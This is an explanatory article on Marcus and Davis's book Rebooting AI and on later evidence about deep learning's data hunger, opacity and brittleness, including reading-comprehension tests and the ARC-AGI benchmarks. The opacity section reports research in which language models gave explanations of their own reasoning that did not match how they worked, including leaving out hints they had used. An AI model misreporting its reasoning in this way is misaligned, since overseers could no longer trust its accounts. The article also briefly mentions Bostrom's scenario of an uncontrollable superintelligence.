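# Rebooting AI (2019): Marcus and Davis on common sense, hybrid systems and trustworthy AI

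## What is Rebooting AI, and what was it answering?

*Rebooting AI: Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* is a book for general readers by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, published by Pantheon Books in September 2019. Marcus and Davis argue that the AI of their day was impressive at particular tasks but did not understand the world it operated in, and that feeding more data to the same methods would not change that. They wanted researchers to build machines with common sense, the everyday knowledge about objects, people and causes that speakers leave unstated. Until such machines existed, they thought, people trusting unreliable systems was a far greater danger than machines outwitting their makers.

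Marcus and Davis did not think human-level AI was out of reach. Nicholas Meverel, reviewing *Rebooting AI* for The University Bookman, described them as "concerned friends" of the field. Around the time the book came out, Marcus said on the *Gary Marcus* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that human-level AI would arrive at some point, and that he was there to explain why current AI was worse than people supposed.

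Marcus trained as a psychologist. His doctorate at MIT, under Steven Pinker, was on how children learn word endings, including why they say "goed" and "breaked". He became a professor at New York University and then founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016, according to Penguin Random House's page for *Rebooting AI*. He left Uber within months. By 2019 he had started a second company, Robust.AI, with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and he told Fridman that the company was interested in physical and psychological reasoning. He therefore had some commercial stake in the kind of AI the book recommends.

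Davis earned a degree in mathematics at MIT and a doctorate in computer science at Yale, and has taught at New York University since 1983. His specialty is commonsense reasoning, or how to write down facts such as "water runs out of a tipped cup" in a form that a program can use. He wrote a textbook on the subject, *Representations of Commonsense Knowledge*. Marcus and Davis say on the *Rebooting AI* website that they began collaborating in 2012, and they list joint research on physical reasoning in people and machines, as well as popular articles on AI.

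### Deep learning, symbolic AI and general intelligence

Much of the book concerns two ways of getting a computer to do something intelligent.

Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers. A neural network is a calculation that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum, for example one that turns negative sums into zero. The last layer outputs the answer, which might be a probability for each of a thousand labels.

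At the start the weights are random and the answers worthless. A training program then feeds in a photograph that a person has labelled "cat". Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.3. The program scores the error with a loss function, commonly minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the right label, which here comes to about 1.20. Calculus shows, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up a little, and the program moves every weight a small step the other way:

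w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the loss and η is the step size. After many passes through perhaps a million photographs, the network may assign "cat" a probability of 0.9, with a loss of about 0.11. Nobody gave the network a definition of a cat, and whatever it has learned about ears and whiskers is spread across millions of weights, where engineers cannot easily read it.

Symbolic AI, which Marcus and Davis also call classical AI, applies explicit rules to symbols. A programmer might enter one rule (if X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z) and two facts (Ruth is a parent of Daniel, and Daniel is a parent of Mia). The program matches the facts to the rule and derives that Ruth is Mia's grandparent. It needs no training examples, it can print its reasoning, and it works equally well for new names because X, Y and Z can stand for anyone.

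The drawback is that somebody has to supply the rules. At Yale, Roger Schank gave programs "scripts", outlines of what normally happens in a situation such as a restaurant visit, so that they could fill in what a story left out. In their fourth chapter, *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can’t Read?*, Marcus and Davis praise the work but concede that it failed to grow. Understanding stories takes many more kinds of knowledge than scripts contain, collecting it all was daunting, and researchers moved on to easier problems such as web search. Anyone building the hybrid systems that the book proposes, which combine neural networks with symbolic parts, has to find a way round the same difficulty.

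Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small range of tasks, such as a program that only plays chess. General AI would handle whatever came along, as a person does. None existed in 2019, so Marcus and Davis used a fictional example, Samantha, the operating system in the 2013 film *Her*, who looks through a man's thousands of old emails and picks out the eighty-six worth saving. Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, notes that they treat "general" and "strong" AI as the same thing, while some engineers reserve "strong" for machines beyond human ability. The line between narrow and general was also clearer then. A single language model today translates, writes programs and answers medical questions without separate training for each, so it is neither clearly narrow nor clearly general.

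### The years from 2012 to 2019

Rebooting AI set out to temper an enthusiasm for deep learning that began in 2012. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. The right label was missing from the network's five best guesses for about 15 per cent of the pictures, compared with about 26 per cent for the runner-up. Within a few years the large technology companies had rebuilt their speech recognition and translation around deep learning. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one.

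Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg gave Facebook five to ten years to get better than human level at vision, hearing, language and general cognition, a statement that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has collected with similar ones. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had long since bet that machines would match human intelligence by 2029. In 2017 he added that people would merge with their machines by 2045 and multiply their intelligence a billionfold, as the New York Journal of Books recalls in its review of *Rebooting AI*. Newspapers seldom questioned these forecasts. When Kurzweil presented a Google search tool for books in 2018, the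 business site Quartz told its readers that the tool would answer any question. Marcus and Davis suggest responding to such announcements by asking what the program actually does.

The promises that came with dates mostly failed. In a later essay for Scientific American, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, Marcus listed driverless cars and automated radiologists among the products that companies had publicized and never delivered. "Never" was too strong for the cars, since Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 and has since extended it to other cities. Radiologists are still working, many of them with AI tools.

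AI raised fears as well as hopes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far beyond human ability in nearly every domain might be impossible to control, and that a slightly wrong goal would then be enough to cause a catastrophe. His best-known example is a machine that is asked for paperclips and sets about turning the planet into them. Musk recommended the book that summer and wrote that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Davis published a critical review of the book in 2015. He and Marcus thought the hopes and the fears rested on the same overestimate of AI. According to getAbstract, another summary service, they think current AI is too limited in scope to be either a threat or a great benefit.

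Marcus had been making this argument for years. In 1999 he and three colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants, after hearing a few minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga", could tell that pattern from a different one even when every syllable was new. He took this as evidence that the mind applies rules with variables, much like the X and Y of the grandparent rule. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he argued that undifferentiated neural networks could not account for human thought, and that a theory of the mind would have to combine networks with symbols. When deep learning made front-page news in 2012, Marcus responded in The New Yorker that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". His January 2018 paper, "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal", set out ten limits of the method. *Rebooting AI* makes the same case to a wider public and adds Davis's knowledge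 of commonsense reasoning.

### Three gaps

Why had well-informed people got it so wrong? Marcus and Davis blame three errors, each of which makes AI look better than it is.

One problem Marcus and Davis describe is the gullibility gap. People credit a machine with a mind because it does something that, until recently, only minds could do. Shortform's summary compares this to calling a car "cranky" on a cold morning, which misleads nobody, but the habit is harder to resist when a computer answers a question or gives directions. In *Nonsense on Stilts*, a later essay about the Google employee Blake Lemoine and the language model LaMDA, Marcus likens the gap to pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in random shapes, such as Mother Teresa in a cinnamon bun. Rodney Brooks has complained of a related mistake, in which people take any AI program for general AI and so think it is much more advanced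 than it is.

The illusory progress gap is the mistake of treating progress on an easy problem as progress on a hard one. For example, a computer's win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* did not mean that fully autonomous cars were close. Marcus explained to Fridman that Go has had the same rules for some 2,500 years and only 361 points where a player can put a stone, while the next sentence in a text could be anything. He said that DeepMind, despite its large budget, had much less success when it tried the techniques behind AlphaGo on language, because reading is a fundamentally different kind of problem.

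Fridman immediately objected that language is much closer to Go than to the physical world, because possible sentences, though numerous, are far more constrained than what can happen in a kitchen. Marcus partly agreed. Programs that work with text have since advanced well ahead of kitchen robots, as Fridman's comparison would suggest. A weaker form of Marcus's warning still holds, which is that success at one task is poor evidence about another until somebody has shown what the two have in common. In 2019, few people could say with confidence which tasks were alike.

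The robustness gap arises when engineers assume that a system that works some of the time will work all of the time with a little more effort or data. A car that keeps its lane on a dry motorway may seem nearly finished, but most of the difficulty lies in rare cases it hasn't yet encountered. Shortform gives the example of a stair-climbing robot. However many obstacles its makers test in the laboratory, it will encounter others in a house, and they won't have prepared it for stairs that are on fire. For most of its history, AI had worked where mistakes did little harm. A bad book recommendation wastes a few seconds of the customer's time, so a system that is usually right is good enough, and its makers get little practice at building one that has to be right every time.

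People make these errors about other machines as well as neural networks. Users also confided in ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built from hand-written rules in the 1960s. The gaps therefore explain why a demonstration can mislead, but not whether deep learning has a limit. Marcus and Davis needed an argument about the method itself to address that question.

### The argument in eight chapters

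The three gaps come from the opening chapter, "Mind the Gap". "What's at Stake" covers the harm that unreliable systems can do when people rely on them, for instance when a program learns from biased records and repeats the bias. "Deep Learning, and Beyond" credits deep learning for its results but argues that it needs too much data, is opaque, and breaks when conditions change.

Two chapters of cases follow. The one on reading covers what a machine would have to know to follow a children's story. "Where's Rosie?", named after the robot maid in the cartoon *The Jetsons*, covers the home. According to Meverel, Marcus and Davis say there that any intelligent creature has to work out five things: where it is, what is happening around it, what to do now, how to do it, and what to plan for the longer term. They observe that robotics firms get by with separate tasks such as picking apples.

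From there on, Marcus and Davis propose solutions. In "Insights from the Human Mind" they draw lessons for AI from cognitive science, including that thought uses many different mechanisms and that children do not start as blank slates. In "Common Sense, and the Path to Deep Understanding" they make their central proposal, that a machine should build cognitive models and reason over them with background knowledge of time, space and causes. These models are internal records of the entities in a situation, their properties and relations, and the events that change them. Marcus and Davis call this ability deep understanding and distinguish it from detecting correlations. Their proposal is the most contestable step in the book. A reader can agree that the networks of 2019 understood nothing and still doubt that adding symbolic parts would produce understanding, or suspect that larger networks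 might. These two chapters are the longest in the book, at 33 and 31 pages, according to the table of contents on the bookseller Fishpond's site.

The last chapter, "Trust", adds an engineer's perspective, discussing the testing, safety margins and human values that a dependable machine would need. A short epilogue describes what such machines might do for medicine and science.

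## Why did the authors think deep learning was not enough?

In the third chapter of *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis argue that deep learning is greedy, because it needs enormous amounts of training data; opaque, because nobody can tell by looking at a network why it gave a particular answer; and brittle, because it fails on cases that a person would find only slightly unusual. *AI’s Trust Problem*, Turck's notes on the book and its launch talk, lists these as the three core problems. Marcus went further and concluded that the shortcomings are inherent in the technique, as MIT Technology Review reported in 2020. If he is right, a better network of the same kind will not remove them.

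Marcus sometimes added a fourth adjective, "shallow". In Flagship Pioneering's *Brittle, Greedy, Opaque, and Shallow*, a 2019 interview with him and Brooks, he called deep learning shallow because it learns that two things tend to occur together but not why. The statistics become unreliable when circumstances change, so shallowness is more his explanation of brittleness than a separate fault.

### The ten limits of 2018

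The book's three complaints condense a list of ten limits that Marcus gave in an earlier paper, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). Most of the ten fit under one of the three complaints.

| Limit | Marcus's illustration | Where it goes in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Needs very large amounts of data | People grasp a new word from one definition | Greedy |
| Learns superficially and transfers poorly | An Atari player fails when the paddle moves | Brittle |
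| Has no natural way to handle hierarchy | Clauses nested inside sentences | Chapter on reading |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" | Chapter on reading |
| Is not transparent enough | Millions or billions of parameters without readable labels | Opaque |
| Makes little use of prior knowledge | A network learns about falling towers from pixels, without Newton's laws | Greedy |
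| Does not inherently separate causation from correlation | Children's height and vocabulary grow together | Chapter on common sense |
| Presumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 season | Brittle |
| Gives answers that people cannot fully trust | A network took a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle | Brittle |
| Is difficult to engineer with | No guarantees when one learned part feeds another | Opaque and brittle |

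Marcus thought deep learning excelled at sorting signals into a limited number of categories, provided that there was enough data and the test data closely resembled the training data. He did not blame the mathematics for its shortcomings. Some of his examples are stronger evidence than others. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from search queries, used a simple statistical model, not a neural network, so its failure shows the risk of relying on any model fitted to past data.

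### Data hunger

Marcus wrote that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. He gave the example of a *schmister*, defined as a sister over 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears this definition once can say whether they have a schmister and whether their best friend does. Marcus attributed this ability to the same rules with variables that he had said infants use.

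He also gave practical examples. He told Flagship Pioneering that a network can learn to translate between English and French because the Canadian parliament produces a huge amount of text in both languages, but that the technique fails for English and Swahili if there is no similar collection. On episode 25 of The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he said that AlphaGo would need another 30 million games to learn to play on a board with 18 lines instead of 19.

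These examples are less convincing now. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, could mostly use invented words sensibly in sentences when given one-line definitions. The definitions were part of its input, and its weights did not change. KataGo, a Go program that David Wu released in 2019, learned to play on many board sizes with a single network. In 2022 Meta trained one translation network on about 200 languages, and what it learned from the large ones helped with the small ones.

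Deep learning still needs large amounts of training data, and the amounts have grown. Meta trained its Llama 3 models (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on little text, estimate that a child meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3's training text was roughly a hundred thousand times larger. The true gap is hard to state because this comparison leaves out everything a child sees and touches.

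In *Marginalia*, his blog notes on the book, Aversa thought the complaint that deep learning needs big data was often a bad argument, like criticizing the discovery of Jupiter's moons for depending on better lenses. That seems fair where the data exist, but the complaint still has force where nobody has recorded them, as with most of what a household robot would have to do. The need for a lot of data now looks like a requirement for training a network, and much less like a limit on what the trained network can learn from one example.

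### Opacity

Marcus counted opacity among deep learning's limitations. A conventional programmer gives variables names such as "last_character_typed" and can trace a fault to a line of code, but the makers of a neural network can identify a unit only by its position, he wrote, for example as node *i* in layer *j*. He worried about this most in medicine and finance, where users may want to know how a system reached a decision. He conceded that opacity might not matter much if a system was robust and self-contained. In *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a sympathetic restatement of Marcus's list, Tsimenidis added that engineers often chain networks together and may find the result impossible to debug.

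Language models can now explain their answers on request, but the explanations can be inaccurate, so the problem remains unsolved. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the calculation inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its explanation was the method taught in schools, carrying the one. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time.

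The same tracing work is also slight evidence against Marcus and Davis. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that internal features for Texas became active as it produced the answer "Austin". When they swapped in the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that its answer depended on a readable intermediate step. But the method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Of the three complaints, opacity has changed least for users of these systems, though specialists can now explain some individual answers with a lot of work.

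### Brittleness and the identity function

The most vivid examples showed how brittle deep learning systems could be. Brooks told Flagship Pioneering that a few pieces of electrical tape could make a driving system mistake a stop sign for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. Marcus described a program that played the Atari game *Breakout* very well but failed when researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle. He also cited an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one irrelevant sentence to each passage in a question-answering test, and average accuracy across sixteen systems fell from 75 to 36 per cent.

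Marcus thought that many such failures had one source, which he believed he had found in 1997 using a far simpler task. He trained small networks on the identity function, f(x) = x. The networks received each number in binary, one digit per input unit, and had to reproduce it on the output units. The training numbers were all even, so their last binary digit was always 0. The networks then copied even numbers they had never seen, but failed on every odd one. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network answered 14 (1110).

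The reason lies in the training rule. Take a simplified network of four input digits with no hidden layer, and look at the one unit that produces the final digit of the output. It computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b, y = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where the x's are the input digits, the w's are weights, b is an adjustable constant and y is the probability that the unit gives to the digit 1. If t is the correct digit and L is again the logarithmic loss, then calculus gives

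∂L/∂wᵢ = (y − t) · xᵢ

So the change to each weight is proportional to its input. Suppose that w₄ starts at 0.1 and everything else at 0, and that the first example is 6, or 0110. Then z is 0, y is 0.5 and t is 0. With a step size of 1, w₂, w₃ and the constant b each fall to −0.5. The weight w₄ stays at 0.1 because x₄ is 0, and it will stay there through any number of even examples while the rest of the unit learns to keep the output at 0. If training ends with w₁, w₂ and w₃ at −1 and b at −3, then the input 1111 gives z = −5.9 and y of about 0.003, and the unit outputs 0. The other three output units were trained on both digits and copy correctly, so the network's output is 1110.

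Marcus's networks had a hidden layer, but the same thing happens in them. The weights from the last input never change, and the last output unit learns only to stay at 0. He reported that adding hidden units or hidden layers did not help. He concluded that such networks could fill in gaps within the training space, the region around the training examples, but could not go beyond it.

The network's answer fits all its training examples. "Copy the number" and "copy the first three digits and write 0" give the same result for every even number, so training on more even numbers could not show which rule was intended. Unlike this kind of network, people tend to favour plain copying.

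A different design can have that leaning. Suppose a single weight w and constant b serve all four positions, so each output digit depends on w·xᵢ + b. Every 1 among the first three digits now trains the weight used for the last digit, and the network copies 15 correctly. Convolution, the standard technique in image recognition, shares weights this way across a picture. Marcus granted that it solves one class of such problems, in which an object moves to a new place, but said the solution was not general. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, warned critics against blaming the newest networks for the faults of earlier ones.

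Transformers, the networks behind current language models, go further. They use the same weights at every position in a text, and a mechanism called attention carries information from one position to another. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that during training, transformers develop components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. Nobody designed these components, and they work even on random sequences.

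Marcus's old problem can still occur in a small part of such a system. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that OpenAI's models could not repeat certain strings. When asked to repeat the Reddit user name SolidGoldMagikarp, one model answered "distribute". Each string had its own entry in the vocabulary but had apparently almost never occurred in the training text, so training had barely adjusted the numbers that represent it.

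In *The Algebraic Mind*, as Marcus recalled in the magazine Nautilus in late 2018, he had predicted failure only for networks that lack machinery for operating on variables. A transformer that copies arbitrary tokens may well have such machinery. If so, transformers don't refute his argument from the 1990s, but they weaken the claim that brittleness is inherent in deep learning, because ordinary training produced the machinery.

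### Familiar objects in strange poses

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) gave better evidence about what was wrong with the large networks of 2018 than small networks from 1997 could. The researchers took detailed 3D models of 30 objects from categories in the ImageNet collection, including a school bus and a fire truck, and used graphics software to picture each one turned and shifted at random. They then gave the pictures to Inception-v3, a leading image classifier of the time. It misclassified about 97 per cent of all poses of objects that it recognized easily in ordinary poses. A rotation of around ten degrees could change its answer. Two other networks trained on ImageNet also misclassified nearly all the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong. When the researchers added such pictures to the training data, the network learned to recognize the objects in them but still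 failed on most poses of other objects in the same categories.

The 97 per cent figure needs careful interpretation, because random poses include extreme close-ups and angles that a photographer would seldom choose. But Alcorn and colleagues also found real photographs that had the same effect. In the example Marcus repeated most often, a network mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplow. He argued in Nautilus that the network had treated snow, which often accompanies snowplows, as what makes something a snowplow. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, compared the odd poses to Picasso paintings. Marcus replied that the photographs were natural images. He was still using the bus example in 2022, in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus, where he wrote that research on such errors had produced no clear answers.

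*A Comparison Between Humans and AI at Recognizing Objects in Unusual Poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) found that people were still better at this task than most networks, including versions of Claude and GPT-4. People who saw the pictures only briefly did about as badly as the weaker networks. Google's Gemini 1.5 was highly robust, so at least one neural network has largely overcome the fault.

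### Puzzles of rising difficulty

By 2025 the argument had moved from pictures to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working at length before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested these models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs need 31 moves and 10 discs need 1,023.

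Ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain difficulty, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they had room for more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt barely helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 5-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed on a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. This suggests that familiarity mattered as well as length.

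Marcus thought this confirmed what he had been saying since 1998. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), he wrote that the models still broke down outside their training distribution and were no substitute for a conventional algorithm, which solves the Tower of Hanoi every time. He admitted that many people also make mistakes with eight discs.

Within days, Alex Lawsen published a rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He pointed out that the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. He also argued that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles needed more text than a model could produce, and that models succeeded when he asked for a program that prints the moves. Lawsen later said that the piece had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but its point about the river crossing was correct. Dellibarda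 Varela and colleagues reran the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only solvable river crossings, models handled cases with more than 100 pairs of travellers. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight discs, even though the solution was well within the limit on length.

So the Apple paper showed only that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a simple procedure for hundreds of steps, which is a smaller finding than its title suggested. Later that year, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi by using separate calls to a small language model for each move and choosing among the answers by vote.

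### Games without instructions

François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Marcus had quoted in 2018, shares much of Marcus's diagnosis. The *Future of AI* chapter in Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, describes deep learning models as large curves fitted to data, with parameters that stay fixed once training ends. It reports language models failing on altered versions of the Monty Hall puzzle, a problem about choosing between three doors, and giving different answers when the wording changes.

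Chollet designed his ARC-AGI benchmark to test this weakness. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. When the ARC Prize Foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, people could solve every task, but ordinary language models scored zero and reasoning models scored a few per cent. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached about 77 per cent.

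The foundation released the next version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal. People solve all of them. The best AI score at release was 0.50 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6, according to the revised edition of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July. On 3 September the foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

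The two results come from different harnesses, the software that shows a model the state of the game, passes on its moves and manages what it can refer back to. The foundation uses the same Standard harness for every company's model, and treats the 62.7 per cent scored on it as the figure to compare with others. The 99.9 per cent came from a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The rise from 0.50 per cent to 62.7 per cent therefore reflects six months of progress, while the further rise to 99.9 per cent came from changing the harness.

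We can't tell from a score how much of the gain comes from better adaptation and how much from practice on similar games. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the view that brittleness is inherent in deep learning, unless the reasoning and the harness count as something other than deep learning. A weaker form of the complaint still holds. Marcus and Davis warned that changes that look trivial to people can disrupt these systems, and in September 2026 changing the harness still moved the score of one of the strongest models by 37 points.

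## Why did they say that computers could not read?

In January 2018 Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba announced that their programs had outscored people on a reading test from Stanford University. Newsweek's headline was "Robots Can Now Read Better than Humans, Putting Millions of Jobs at Risk", and CNN's was only slightly less alarming. In *Six questions to ask yourself when reading about AI*, published in Quartz, Marcus and Davis complained that both headlines oversold a minor advance. They gave their full reply in the fourth chapter of *Rebooting AI*, where they tried out search engines, voice assistants and question-answering programs and concluded that computers were "still functionally illiterate" and that deep learning would not solve the problem. They were largely right about the programs of 2018, but their forecast about deep learning has held up much less well.

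### A test that rewards copying

The Stanford test was SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. For *SQuAD* (2016), Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues collected more than 100,000 questions that online workers had written about Wikipedia articles. Each question comes with a paragraph that contains the answer word for word, so a program only has to choose where the answer starts and ends. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact pointed out in *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* that a single cut and paste is enough to answer each question.

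SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to one of the accepted answers. F1 gives credit for overlapping words. If P is the share of the program's words that belong to the accepted answer, and R is the share of the accepted answer's words that the program found, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the accepted answer is "John Elway" and the program picks out "quarterback John Elway", the exact-match score is 0, but precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

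The headlines were about exact match. Alibaba's program scored 82.44 and Microsoft's 82.650, against 82.304 for people, according to Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives the same human score and adds that people scored 91.221 on F1. The gap between the two human scores suggests that people often lost points by choosing a slightly longer or shorter phrase, not by misreading the paragraph. The human score also depends on who measures it. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test, put human F1 on SQuAD at 0.807, where SQuAD's makers had found 0.905. Alibaba's lead of 0.14 of a point means very little when measurements of human performance differ by ten points. Microsoft's own researchers didn't claim that the problem was solved. In HeraldNet's *AI can read. Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines*,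 Jianfeng Gao of Microsoft described a question that needed "very simple reasoning" and said that the machine could not get it.

The experiment with irrelevant sentences, which Marcus cited as a case of brittleness, gave a better reason for doubt. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used a program to generate sentences that looked like answers but weren't. The program took a question, such as "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", and swapped key words for related ones, so that "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign". It then chose a false answer of the right grammatical type, here "Central Park", and combined it with the altered question to make a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Online workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that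 answered the original question. Jia and Liang then added the sentence to the end of the paragraph.

Marcus and Davis use an example from Jia and Liang in their third chapter. A leading program correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, based on a paragraph that gave his age. Jia and Liang then added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the program's answer changed to Jeff Dean. Davis later posted a correction because he and Marcus had slightly misdescribed the question.

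The well-known fall in average F1 from 75 to 36 somewhat overstates the damage, because Jia and Liang tried up to five sentences on each system and counted the worst result. When they added one randomly chosen approved sentence instead, the sixteen systems averaged only about 46, while people's average fell from 92.6 to 89.2. So the systems had mostly learned to find a phrase of the right type near words that matched the question. This usually works on Wikipedia paragraphs, which seldom contain misleading matches.

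### Thirty pieces of silver

*If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* explains the method behind Google Talk to Books, the search tool that Kurzweil presented in 2018. Google had indexed the sentences in 100,000 books and converted each one into a vector, a list of numbers meant to encode its meaning. When a user typed a question, the program converted it into a vector too and returned the twenty sentences with the most similar vectors.

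A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(q, s) = (q · s) / (|q| |s|)

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the idea. If the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0), a sentence at (0.6, 0.8, 0) scores 0.96 and one at (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.36. The program would show the first sentence without working out what the question is asking for.

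Marcus and Davis asked who had betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver. Six of the twenty results correctly identified Judas, while nine concerned Micah the Ephraimite, a much more obscure figure from the Book of Judges. When they changed "pieces of silver" to "coins", Judas appeared in only two of the twenty. When they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", he did not appear at all. This is the best evidence in the chapter about the search tools, because the three questions clearly have the same answer.

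The tool also failed when no single sentence contained the answer. It could not list the seven Horcruxes in the Harry Potter books, perhaps because no book in the index listed them together. It could not name the oldest Supreme Court justice in 1980 either, though a person can work this out in a couple of minutes by looking up the justices and comparing their ages.

Google's main search engine avoided most of these problems by matching words and counting links to find pages on the right subject, which users then read themselves. Its mistakes were easier to see when it tried to answer questions directly. In April 2018, when Marcus and Davis asked who was currently on the Supreme Court, it answered "John Roberts", and its list of related people included Antonin Scalia, who was dead. When asked about the first bridge ever built, it gave an iron bridge from 1779. They thought that Watson, the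 IBM program that won *Jeopardy!*, could also succeed mostly by finding the right page, since almost 95 per cent of the answers on that show are titles of Wikipedia pages.

### Almanzo and the lost wallet

Marcus and Davis used a passage from *Farmer Boy*, a children's book by Laura Ingalls Wilder, to show what reading involves. Almanzo, who is nine, has found a wallet full of money in the street. He asks Mr. Thompson whether he has lost a wallet. Mr. Thompson jumps, slaps a hand to his pocket and shouts that he has, with fifteen hundred dollars in it. "Is this it?" Almanzo asks. Mr. Thompson snatches the wallet, counts the money twice and says, with relief, that the boy didn't steal any of it.

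Marcus and Davis wrote that a good reading program should be able to answer five questions about this passage. They spelled out the reasoning for the questions about the slapped pocket and "Is this it?". The other three require the reader to infer just as much that Wilder leaves out.

| Question | What the reader has to supply |
|---|---|
| Why did Mr. Thompson slap his pocket? | People keep wallets in pockets and can feel them through the cloth. Someone who hears that he may have lost something important checks at once. |
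| Did he know that he had lost the wallet before Almanzo spoke? | People can drop things without noticing. |
| What does Almanzo mean by "Is this it?" | "This" is the wallet in Almanzo's hand and "it" is the one Mr. Thompson lost. They turn out to be the same wallet. |
| Who almost lost $1,500? | Whoever owns a wallet normally owns the money in it, and a man who gets his money back has only almost lost it. |
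| Was all the money still there? | A man who had counted his money and found some missing would not sigh with relief. |

Readers also adjust this knowledge to the circumstances. Mr. Thompson would not have reacted so urgently to news of Almanzo's grandmother's wallet. He could easily have dropped his own wallet without noticing, but he would almost certainly have noticed a robber taking it at knifepoint. Marcus and Davis therefore doubted that anyone could write this knowledge down as a list of fixed facts about wallets.

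The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle had a website where visitors could try strong question-answering models. On 16 November 2018 Marcus and Davis entered the story and four questions, all easier than the ones in the table. The model correctly answered how much money was in the pocketbook and who owned it, but got the other two questions wrong. It answered "counted the money" when they asked what was in the pocketbook, and "Mr. Thompson" when they asked who had found it. Four questions are a very small test, but the mistakes are what we would expect of a program that picks phrases out of a passage, and they look much like the Jeff Dean error.

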